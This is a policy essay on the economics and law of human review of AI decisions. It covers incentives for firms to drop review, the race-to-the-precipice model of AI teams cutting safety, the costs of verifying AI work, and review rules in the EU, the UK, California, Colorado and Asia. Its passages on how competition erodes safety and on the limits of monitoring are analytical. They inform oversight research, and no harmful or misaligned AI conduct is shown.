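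In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey argue that courts, universities and the press gain legitimacy from the way people work together in them, and that automation removes moments when people would stop to reflect or disagree. An organisation whose staff no longer handle difficult cases may be slower to notice that a rule has become unjust. But Hartzog and Silbey go too far in calling today's AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". If AI handled a court's routine paperwork, judges could have more time for hearings. The danger they describe is greatest when AI also takes over the contested cases.

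### When legitimacy alone can justify review

When a decision does serious harm that an appeal cannot undo, such as imprisoning someone, removing a child from a family or cutting off a person's only income, legitimacy can justify human review beforehand even if the review does not reduce errors. The case is stronger when a public body decides, because people cannot choose a different one. The case for prior review also covers findings of blame, such as an accusation of fraud or a dismissal for misconduct, because the accused should be able to answer the charge before someone acts on it.

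Some decisions have no agreed right answer, so organisations cannot use error rates to decide who should make them. For example, reasonable officials may disagree about whether hardship justifies an exception to a rule. An official who makes that choice can explain which values she put first, and the public can hold her or her superiors to account for it. A client who has paid for a professional's judgement is also entitled to it, even if the AI's draft would have been just as good.

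Human review adds little legitimacy when an organisation renews a parking permit, issues a small refund or approves a request that meets published rules. Applicants in these cases usually want a quick answer, and the few who dispute a decision can appeal.

The choice is hardest when review makes results worse. Suppose reviewers correct 100 wrongful refusals of a benefit but refuse 150 people whom the AI would rightly have approved. Fifty more people would then go without money they were owed, which is a lot of harm to accept for a fairer process. The organisation could let reviewers overturn refusals but not approvals. No applicant would then lose a benefit because of the review, though taxpayers would cover any mistaken payments. This does not work for daycare places or transplant organs, because giving one to one person denies it to another.

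## Does a firm that drops review gain a lasting advantage?

A firm that drops review can get ahead of its rivals, but they can soon do the same. Its lead lasts only if it wins customers who stay or has something rivals can't quickly copy, such as an AI that does better without reviewers than with them. Dropping review can also pay because other people bear the losses from the firm's mistakes. The firm may then prosper even though the review was worth far more than it cost.

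### Why the pressure grows

If a task takes 10 hours to do and 2 hours to review, dropping review cuts the total from 12 hours to 10, which makes a firm 1.2 times as fast. If AI cuts the 10 hours to half an hour of staff time and review still takes 2 hours, dropping review cuts the total from 2.5 hours to half an hour, which makes the firm 5 times as fast.

Review takes 2 hours with or without AI, so at $100 an hour, the firm saves $200 per task by dropping it. If errors are as common and as costly as before, review is just as worthwhile. But AI increases how far a firm that skips review can undercut a rival that keeps it, from a sixth (charging $1,000 instead of $1,200) to four-fifths (charging $50 instead of $250). With AI and 500 hours of staff time, the firm can also complete 1,000 tasks while the rival completes 200.

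A customer who expects unchecked errors to cost her more than $200 per task should still pay for the review, provided she knows which firm reviews its work. She has little reason to pay if the errors hurt somebody else.

The fivefold figure also holds only if nothing else takes time. If the firm spends 5 hours on each job waiting for the client to answer questions, dropping review cuts the total from 7.5 hours to 5.5, which makes the firm less than 1.4 times as fast as before.

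### When the firm gains and others lose

Let g be what a firm saves per output by dropping review. As before, p is the error rate and L the loss from each escaped error. For simplicity, suppose that review catches every error and never spoils a correct output, so that it prevents an average loss of pL per output. If the firm bears only a share s of that loss, it drops review whenever g is greater than s·pL. Dropping review is harmful overall when g is less than pL. When g is between s·pL and pL, the firm gains from dropping review, but others lose more than it gains.

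If an insurer has an error rate of 2%, a loss of $5,000 per escaped error and a review cost of $20 per draft, the expected loss per unreviewed draft (pL) is $100 and the saving from dropping review (g) is $20. The insurer therefore keeps review only if it bears at least a fifth of the loss. When wrongly refused customers give up, it bears almost none of the loss and so has a financial incentive to drop review.

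If AI improves until only 0.2% of drafts are wrong, the expected loss per draft, pL, falls to $10. Review then costs $10 more per draft than it saves, and a rival that wins business from the insurer by dropping review benefits customers.

Competition adds another motive to drop review. Suppose two insurers are alike and, if only one drops review, it takes business worth b from the other. The rival loses as much as the firm gains, so this transfer has no net social benefit. The table shows each firm's gain or loss compared with both keeping review, with b set at $30 per draft.

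| Share of the loss the firm bears | Drops review alone | Keeps review alone | Both drop review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$40 | −$30 | +$10 | Both drop it, and both profit |
| 30% | +$20 | −$30 | −$10 | Both drop it, and both lose |
| 60% | −$10 | −$30 | −$40 | Both keep it |

Only the middle row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each insurer does better by dropping review whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had kept it. This happens when s·pL is between g and g + b, which here means firms bear between 20% and 50% of the loss. Both insurers would then welcome a binding rule that made them keep review.

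When firms bear 10% of the loss, neither wants to bring review back. Their customers need protection, and talks between the firms would not provide it. But the case becomes a prisoner's dilemma if price competition forces both firms to pass the $20 saving on to customers, because each firm is then left with $10 of losses and no saving to offset them.

If customers can recognise reviewed work and prefer it, b is negative. A firm that loses $15 of business per draft by dropping review alone would keep review even if it bore only 10% of the loss.

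### The race model

The general argument that competition erodes AI safety predates today's AI systems. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

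A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity", and it measures how much a team minds losing.

When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Each extra win is worth e times the team's safety level. But with n teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and the cut makes disaster more likely in those cases, for an average loss of x/n. The gain and loss balance when safety equals μ/(e·n). With two teams and both e and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80% do. If two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they choose full safety.

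The race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, neither team cuts safety if both teams' skill levels are unknown. If each team knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is about 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to go faster. If both teams also know each other's skill, the chance rises to 42%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

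In this model, teams cut safety even though a disaster would leave the winner with nothing. Making firms pay for their mistakes may therefore not stop them from cutting safety if they badly fear losing. But in most markets losing is less final. An insurer that comes second still has customers and can copy the winner's methods, so it has less reason to cut safety. The model fits AI labs better if they believe that the first to build a very capable system will keep its lead.

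### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result is

w·t / S

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time a mistake takes to reveal itself, and S is the expert's experience. A compiler finds some programming errors in milliseconds, whereas a bad venture capital investment may take years to fail, and whoever approved it remains responsible throughout. Experience lets an expert foresee the result sooner, but experienced people cost more. If their wages rise faster than their efficiency, checking becomes more expensive.

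A firm automates a task when that costs less than a person's wage, and checks the result when that fits its budget for checking. Computing power can push the cost of automation towards zero, but checking relies on experts, who take years to train, and AI is taking over the junior work they used to learn from. Catalini and his co-authors therefore expect more and more tasks to enter a "runaway risk zone", where AI can do the work cheaply but nobody can afford to check it.

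They measure the resulting harm as the amount of AI work, times the share nobody verifies, times how far the AI departs from what people want. If agents do 1,000 units of work, people verify 60% of it, and the AI departs from their wishes by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the harm is 40 units. If the work grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the harm is 400 units. Firms bear only part of this harm. They also receive only part of the benefit of their own checking, because the tools and failure records it produces help others too. Each firm therefore checks less than would be best for everyone.

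Catalini and colleagues model how these forces could interact, but don't estimate their size from data. They take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, so we can't use the model to work out how large the unverified share is or when it will become dangerous. In *Import AI 447*, Clark enjoyed the paper's ideas but suspected its economic theory was there more for show than to support the argument.

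Much of the argument depends on checking staying expensive. Catalini and his co-authors accept that better monitoring tools could make it cheaper, as the AI assistant did in the Los Angeles court experiment. They are more pessimistic about using AI to check AI, because both may have the same blind spots. Tests of automated code reviewers show that this risk is real, but Catalini and his co-authors assume that the penalty for shared blind spots is large and do not measure it.

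The paper also argues that once AI makes the work itself cheap, lasting advantage goes to firms that can certify the results and pay when those results are wrong. Each dispute or failure a firm investigates adds to records that make later checks cheaper and that newcomers can't easily copy. A firm that drops review stops collecting much of this evidence. It can also lose its experienced reviewers, so reversing the decision may take years.

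### Does faster production become more output?

If review were the main constraint on firms, those that dropped it should pull far ahead. The best evidence on where the gains from AI go comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. It compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption may have been using AI privately.

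| Stage of work | Activity after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of activity without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and his co-authors attribute the difference to the human work that remains, including reviewing pull requests and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. If code and human effort counted equally at one stage, doubling the code alone would raise that stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

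These figures identify people as the bottleneck, but most of the shrinkage, from 17.3 to 2.5, happens before a colleague would normally review anything. If review explained the whole of the remaining drop from pull requests to releases, removing it would raise releases from 1.3 to 2.5 times their original level, a factor of about 1.9. That gain is large but far less than fivefold, and the estimate is probably too high because people also have to decide what to build and when to release it. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly likewise lists product decisions, design, testing and compliance among the old bottlenecks. It cites data on 28 million automated software runs from CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and releasing code. The data showed that activity on unfinished changes had surged, while the flow of changes into the main code was flat or falling.

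Customer demand also limits the advantage a firm gains from dropping review. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may take longer to find an audience. In either case, a firm that released twice as many would gain little.

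The study is a limited test of dropping review. It did not compare firms that review with firms that don't, and it covers little of the software that companies buy or build for their own use. Counting releases may also understate progress, because one release can contain many more improvements than before. The bottleneck may ease if future AI writes code that needs less checking. The company that doubled its merged pull requests while cutting human review doesn't show whether the advantage lasts either, because He and colleagues measured its code and not its profits.

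### What can make review pay

Liability raises s, the share of the loss that the firm bears. If one victim in four sues and recovers her full loss, s is 25%. At that level, both firms in the two-insurer example would still drop review, though they would regret it. Courts could raise s to 100% by awarding successful victims four times their loss. The law could also raise s by making it easier to claim.

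Liability works less well for disasters. A start-up with $2 million that causes $200 million in losses can pay for at most 1% of them, whatever a court decides. Catalini and colleagues therefore propose requiring firms with highly autonomous agents to carry insurance or set aside capital in proportion to the harm they could do. They concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the risks of the most powerful systems.

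Insurance encourages review only if firms that skip it pay more. Suppose an insurer of AI risks covers the whole expected loss of $100 per draft and charges $100 whether or not a firm reviews its drafts. The firm then saves $20 by dropping review and bears none of the resulting losses, so insurance makes the problem worse. The insurer can prevent this by leaving the firm to pay part of each loss, or by charging less to firms that can show their reviewers catch errors. To do this, it needs incident reports and logs it can inspect, which Catalini and his co-authors want regulators to require in a standard form. Their case for insurance is theoretical, and they do not show that insurers price AI risks this way.

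Customers can demand evidence too. If they can't tell which work has been reviewed, they won't pay extra for review, and cheaper unreviewed work displaces reviewed work. A firm can prevent this by promising to cover its customers' losses. In the example, that promise costs $100 per draft without review and nothing with review, so a rival that skips review can't afford to match it. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, quotes Catalini's prediction that companies able to understand and underwrite such risks "will be the ones that profit". Such a promise doesn't cover people who aren't customers, such as pedestrians or job applicants.

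Concern for reputation discourages firms from dropping review when people notice errors quickly and know whom to blame. Deloitte's invented citations embarrassed the firm because outsiders could look them up. But few people would ever learn that a lender's AI had wrongly turned down one applicant in fifty.

Even a firm that bears its own losses can misjudge them. Knight Capital had a strong incentive to double-check its software update, yet it did not require anyone to do so. Incentives can lead managers to prevent an error only if they realise it could happen.

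### Will firms without human staff win?

Some people expect competition to eliminate human review because they think companies with no employees will beat those that have them. Lukic, Kataeva and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals*, written for the Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on adopting AI. They imagine a company run by a hierarchy of AI agents under an AI chief executive. It would pay no wages, work around the clock, apply every lesson across all its agents and change strategy weekly.

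No such company existed when they wrote, and they did not know whether the first would appear in five years or fifteen. They counted more than 100 start-ups founded since 2022 that reported "autonomous capabilities", and about half of these offered agents to replace particular jobs. An AI coding agent cost $9 an hour, compared with $30 to $75 for a programmer. But agents had trouble coordinating with one another, and no country recognised an AI as a legal person, so human founders would have to sign documents and take on the legal duties.

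Their opening example is an insurer with no staff that charges half the usual premium and settles claims in minutes. The speed is plausible but may not be much of an advantage. Allianz already handles food-spoilage claims in Australia in under five minutes, with a person making the final decision. The low premium is harder to believe. If an ordinary insurer spends 70 cents of every premium dollar on claims, removing all its other costs would cut the premium by at most 30%. To halve it, the new insurer would have to pay out less, by detecting more fraud, choosing safer customers or refusing valid claims. It would also have to survive fraudsters who found one weakness in its software and exploited it thousands of times.

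Lukic and colleagues expect customers to doubt that such an insurer would honour its policies. They suggest that established firms could act as guarantors, lending their reputation or covering the newcomer's promises. A guarantor that risks its own money would want to check how the AI decides claims, so some human review might move to the guarantor instead of disappearing.

The case for AI-only firms is strongest where the AI is better than its reviewers. If reviewers make more correct outputs wrong than wrong outputs correct, as the dermatologists did when they overruled CORA, a competitor that drops review has lower costs and is more accurate, so rivals would have to copy it or lose. AI-only firms could also do well where mistakes do little harm and customers see them at once, as with advertising images. Lukic and colleagues expect the first such firms in software, digital marketing and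 automated trading. Knight's 45-minute failure is a reason for caution about trading, where errors can ruin a firm before anyone has time to learn from them.

### May competitors agree to keep review?

If firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, they would benefit from agreeing to keep review, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In September 2026, support for slowing AI led to an antitrust suit, and an agreement to keep human review could face a similar challenge.

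If companies jointly promised to review every output, they would raise costs and slow delivery for all their customers, which is the kind of effect antitrust law exists to prevent. Companies that each decide independently to keep review have made no agreement.

An agreement among competitors to keep review may break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence. Such agreements deserve suspicion because firms could use safety as a pretext. If review costs $20 per draft and prevents only $10 of losses, an agreement to keep it protects slower firms at their customers' expense.

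Regulators could publish guidance that distinguishes agreements on how much to review from cooperation on testing reviewers or reporting failures. Companies could share records of AI errors without discussing prices, output or release dates. In the race model, teams that know how close their rivals are may cut safety to stay ahead, which is another reason to leave release plans and progress out of such talks.

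Even a lawful agreement would be easy to evade, because a firm could make its review nominal and its rivals would see only that a person had signed. The parties would need an outsider to measure catch rates, perhaps with sentinel items that the firms had not seen. A law that requires the same checks of every firm avoids the antitrust risk, but only for firms within its jurisdiction.

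## How do legal review requirements differ, and do they shift business between jurisdictions?

Laws on human review differ most in when the review happens. Some require a firm to involve a person before a decision takes effect, while others let software decide and give anyone who loses out the right to ask for a review afterwards. The first kind can cost a firm several times as much as the second. There is little evidence that firms have moved business elsewhere to avoid it, but lawmakers have loosened or delayed several of the rules, partly in response to one another.

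### The European ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing an online loan. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

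A firm could try to escape the ban by having an employee pass on whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the agency could escape Article 22 because it had not refused the loan, and the lender might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

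The court did not define how much reliance is too much. A lender is probably safe if its staff depart from the score in a third of cases, but may not be if they do so in only 1% of cases, even if the score is so accurate that 1% is about right. A test based on how often reviewers disagree with the AI therefore gets harder to pass as the AI improves.

Courts can also look at what the reviewers did. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases of drivers it shut out of its app for suspected fraud, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal concluded that the staff's role was little more than symbolic. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

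### The AI Act requires overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Firms that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority.

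This does not generally require someone to review each output. A lender could probably comply with a few trained supervisors who monitor thousands of decisions and can intervene (humans "on the loop" rather than "in the loop").

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities. The second check adds little if both people make the same mistake because two faces look alike.

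These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments postponing them took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, as 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

### Britain allows automation with safeguards

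The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes how the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted the general ban on automating significant decisions on 5 February 2026. Firms may now automate these decisions if they tell the people affected, let them comment, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* notes that strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

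The safeguards apply only to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". They therefore don't cover a firm that puts a competent reviewer in charge of each decision, but they do cover one that adds a nominal reviewer. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of UK data law that covers the police, now contains the same test.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data law, describes good practice in ICO's *Human review*. It expects reviewers to be independent and trained, with a manageable caseload, and wants firms to log each time they override the AI and why. It also suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, which is similar to using sentinel items. But its detailed guidance on the new law was still a draft when the ICO opened a consultation in March 2026.

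### California and Colorado

California's rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. They cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, but only if technology fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved in the decision, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If no such person is involved, the business must notify people beforehand and usually let them opt out. It can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

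Health insurers in California have faced a stricter rule since January 2025. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must first consider the patient's history and circumstances. Software can still approve care by itself, so the state requires prior human review only for the decisions most likely to harm patients.

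Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, starts on 1 January 2027. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision about, for example, a loan, job or home. A consumer who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for a review by someone who is trained, has the authority to change the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output".

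Colorado's duty to provide human review applies even when AI only influences a decision, so a lender there cannot avoid it by adding an employee to the process, as a lender in California might. But the lender must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the firm 60 days to fix the problem. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the law because many industries are exempt and consumers cannot sue.

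In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed detailed rules for human review. Where feasible, the reviewer should not have made the original decision or work under the person who did. Managers must not steer or retaliate against the reviewer. Software covered by the law must not assist the review. This seems too strict, because in the Los Angeles court experiment an AI assistant that pointed to the relevant passages made reviewers faster and more accurate. The department issued a revised draft in October, so the final rules may differ.

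### Asian rules

China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects their rights, and refuse the decision if it was made solely by automated means. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms also require platforms to let staff intervene, partly so that feeds promote content in line with official values.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Firms that offer "high-impact" AI, such as AI for loan screening, must have people manage and supervise it. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

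The World Economic Forum outlines three other approaches. Singapore's financial regulator has proposed guidelines that would hold banks' boards and senior managers accountable for AI risks. Malaysia has proposed a right to review by a competent person with the power to overturn the AI's decision. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, bans obstructing or disabling the means people use to control AI.

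The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | What triggers it | What a person must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | Take part meaningfully beforehand, or intervene on request if an exception applies | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI system | Oversee the system; two people verify biometric matches | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
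| UK data law | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene on request | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, automated decisions | Technology that substantially replaces human decisions | Hear an appeal, if the firm offers no opt-out | $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional |
| California, health insurance | Refusal, delay or change of care on medical grounds | Make the decision | Fines; wilful violations can be crimes |
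| Colorado | Software that materially influences an adverse decision | Reconsider on request, if commercially reasonable | $20,000 per violation |
| China, privacy law | Solely automated decision with a major effect | Decide instead, if the person refuses automation | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
| South Korea | High-impact AI | Manage and supervise the system | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |
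| Singapore, proposed | Banks' use of AI | Oversee AI risks, up to board level | None of its own, because guidelines are not law |
| Malaysia, proposed | Automated decision | Review with power to overrule | Not yet settled |

South Korea's maximum fine is less than many firms would pay to employ one reviewer for a year, so it gives a large lender little reason to comply. Colorado's fines could add up much faster, and a lender that ignored 150 requests for review could in theory owe $3 million.

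### One lender in three places

Suppose an online lender uses the same AI in Germany, Britain and Colorado. In each place it receives 10,000 applications a month, approves 7,000 and refuses 3,000. Its reviewers cost $60 an hour and take 20 minutes to check a refusal before it goes out. Where applicants can ask for a review, 5% of those refused do so, and each review takes an hour because the reviewer has to consider new evidence and write a reply.

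In Germany, the lender first has to check whether an exception to Article 22 applies. It could argue that automation is necessary for the loan contract, but this is hard to show if rival lenders use staff instead. It could ask applicants for explicit consent, but would then need a manual process for those who say no. If no exception applies, someone has to consider all 3,000 refusals properly before they go out. This takes 1,000 hours a month, and applicants have to wait for a reviewer.

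EU member states were due to apply a newer consumer credit directive from 20 November 2026. It lets applicants request human intervention, including a review of the decision, whenever automated processing played a part in assessing their credit. The lender may therefore have to review 150 cases a second time.

In Britain, the AI can send the refusal at once. The lender has to tell applicants that it used automation and offer them a review. If 5% of refused applicants ask for one, the reviews take 150 hours a month.

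In Colorado, the lender has 30 days to tell the applicant about the decision and the software's role in it. It can include this in the notice that federal credit law already requires. Under the August proposal, the Colorado Department of Law would not accept "internal standards" as a reason for refusal, but would accept a credit score and length of employment. The applicant can then ask for a review.

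How long that review takes depends on what it has to cover. In one of the department's examples, a shop uses software to refuse a customer a store credit card. The reviewer can stop once she finds that the software worked properly and the customer's credit score was below the threshold. If each check like this takes 20 minutes, 150 of them take 50 hours.

| Place | When a person reviews | Hours a month | Cost a month | Cost per approved loan |
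|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, no exception | Before every refusal and again on request | 1,150 | $69,000 | $9.86 |
| Germany, with an exception | On request | 150 | $9,000 | $1.29 |
| Britain | On request | 150 | $9,000 | $1.29 |
| Colorado, full review | On request | 150 | $9,000 | $1.29 |
| Colorado, check of the software | On request | 50 | $3,000 | $0.43 |

The largest difference is between the two German rows, so whether an exception applies matters more to this lender than whether it operates in Germany or Britain. Uncertainty about the law could therefore cost the lender more than complying with it.

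The extra German reviews also help applicants. Suppose 5% of refusals are wrong, which is 150 a month. If reviewers catch 60% of them beforehand, 90 applicants get their loans. If review happens only on request, and 15% of wrongly refused applicants ask for it and 90% of those succeed, about 20 get their loans. Including later requests from applicants whose wrong refusals the reviewers missed, the stricter German process corrects about 78 more refusals a month than review only on request, at about $770 each. This is worth the money if a wrongly refused applicant typically loses more than $770, but not if they can get a similar loan elsewhere the next day.

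The cheapest Colorado review is seriously flawed because someone who checks only that the software applied its threshold correctly will never discover that the threshold is wrong. Such a reviewer would have approved Robodebt's unlawful debts. The example also fits poorly with the statute, which directs reviewers to consider the primary evidence.

### How rules could move business

The lender would not escape these laws by moving its headquarters, because they depend on where its customers are. The GDPR applies to foreign firms that offer services to people in the EU, and the AI Act applies to foreign firms whose AI output is used there. Colorado's law applies to firms that do business in the state and protects anyone who seeks an opportunity from them there.

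The stricter process adds $8.57 to the cost of each approved loan. If the lender earns $500 on a typical loan, that is little reason to leave the German market. But if it earns $3 on each $100 instalment loan for shoes, reviewing every refusal would cost more than the loans earn. Strict rules on prior review are therefore most likely to drive out small, frequent, low-margin services.

Firms can also use reviewers abroad. At $15 an hour, the German reviews would cost $17,250 a month instead of $69,000. The GDPR does not require reviewers to live in the EU, although it restricts sending personal data abroad. Reviewers would also need to know the language and local conditions well enough to judge each case.

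A firm that is unsure of the rules may delay a launch. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in 2024 after Irish regulators objected to its plans for training data, and released it there in March 2025. Apple also delayed AI features in the EU, citing competition law. Neither delay was about human review, but both show that regulation can affect where products appear first. Products may also launch earlier where a state waives its rules, as Utah did for AI prescribing.

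Strict rules can also spread to other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect": if a market is too large to abandon and a product is costly to vary between countries, firms follow the EU's rules everywhere. Human review is less likely to spread this way because it is easy to vary. The lender's software can use each applicant's country to send German refusals to a person for review and British ones directly to applicants. Extending the German process to Britain would cost $60,000 a month, so the lender would do it only if running two processes cost more. Logs, explanations and stop buttons are more likely to spread because the lender only has to build them into the software once.

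Finally, a firm might stay in a jurisdiction and change how it describes its process. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) states that only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO points out that many organisations call their systems "decision support" because a person keeps some role, but the survey cannot show how often that role is meaningful.

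New York City's law on hiring software requires bias audits only if the software substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered.

### What the GDPR did to investment and competition

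Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared young technology firms in the EU and the United States. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, EU firms had 17.6% fewer deals with investors per week relative to American ones, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller. The study covered only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce the law.

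*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found larger effects, estimating that the law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave and that the number of new apps then fell by half. These apps closed or never appeared, rather than moving to another country. Google was also removing apps that broke its own rules in those years, which makes it harder to tell how many of the exits the law caused.

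Rules also appear to spread across jurisdictions. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), by Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites and found that they cut back their use of outside technology providers after the GDPR, even where the law did not bind them. Google lost less than its competitors and gained market share.

These results apply only partly to human review, because the GDPR governs almost everything a firm does with personal data and Article 22 is a small part of it. Many of the GDPR's costs, such as legal advice and redesigning software, are also largely fixed, so they burden small firms most, which helps explain why Google gained. The cost of review depends mainly on the number of cases. A lender with a tenth of the applications needs about a tenth of the reviewers, so a review duty should favour large firms less than the GDPR did. It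 would place a greater burden on firms that make many decisions with little profit on each.

Europe's experience suggests that a broad, uncertain law can discourage new products, but it does not show that a narrow duty to have people review loan refusals would do the same.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

There is little direct evidence on review rules because most are new or not yet in force. The clearest changes so far are in the laws themselves. The UK loosened its rules in February 2026, and the EU postponed its own in July. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes Colorado's move to a narrower law to concern about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and in the EU's agreement to delay. So the EU's delay helped Colorado's lawmakers justify the change before anyone could know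 what the original rules would have cost in either place.

Companies have also fought rules instead of leaving. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's law in court, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months to comply with the new rules. Crenshaw (2026) complained on its behalf, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. The criticism is fair, but the lack of figures also makes it hard for the Chamber to show that the rules are too expensive.

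The British government estimated that its reform would save businesses about £4.7 million a year in legal advice, according to the ICO. That is only about £107 a year for each of the roughly 44,000 businesses that the ICO thinks use automated decision-making. The ICO estimates that reading its new guidance once will cost a business £111. The savings could be much larger if firms also cut reviewers, but the government's estimate does not include that.

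In 2024, under the old ban, 75% of UK financial firms used AI. Of their uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. If the fully autonomous share rises sharply in Britain but not in comparable EU countries, the change in the law is a likely cause. An equal rise in both would more likely be due to better AI.

The World Economic Forum calls the contrast between the stricter Asian countries and lightly regulated Australia and New Zealand a "natural experiment". It argues that legal penalties make firms invest in human judgement, while reputational risk only makes them write a policy. That is plausible, but the Forum presents no data on spending or errors in either group. It also counts Singapore and Malaysia among the strict countries, although their rules were still proposals.

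### Narrowing the gap

Mutual recognition saves firms from duplicating work because each jurisdiction accepts compliance with another's rules. Colorado does something similar when it accepts a federal credit notice with a few additions. The EU goes further on data transfers. In December 2025 it renewed its finding that British law protects personal data essentially as well as its own, even though Britain was about to loosen its rules on automated decisions. But a British lender with German customers still has to follow Article 22 of the GDPR.

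Recognising another jurisdiction's review rules is risky if the rules differ in substance. If Germany accepted Colorado's lightest review, lenders would choose it, and German applicants would lose protection that their parliament and the EU had voted for. Regulators could reduce this risk by agreeing on a test for reviewers. For example, a lender's reviewers might have to correct at least half of the wrongful refusals planted among ordinary cases and wrongly change no more than 1% of correct decisions. Regulators in all three places could then accept the same results without adopting identical laws.

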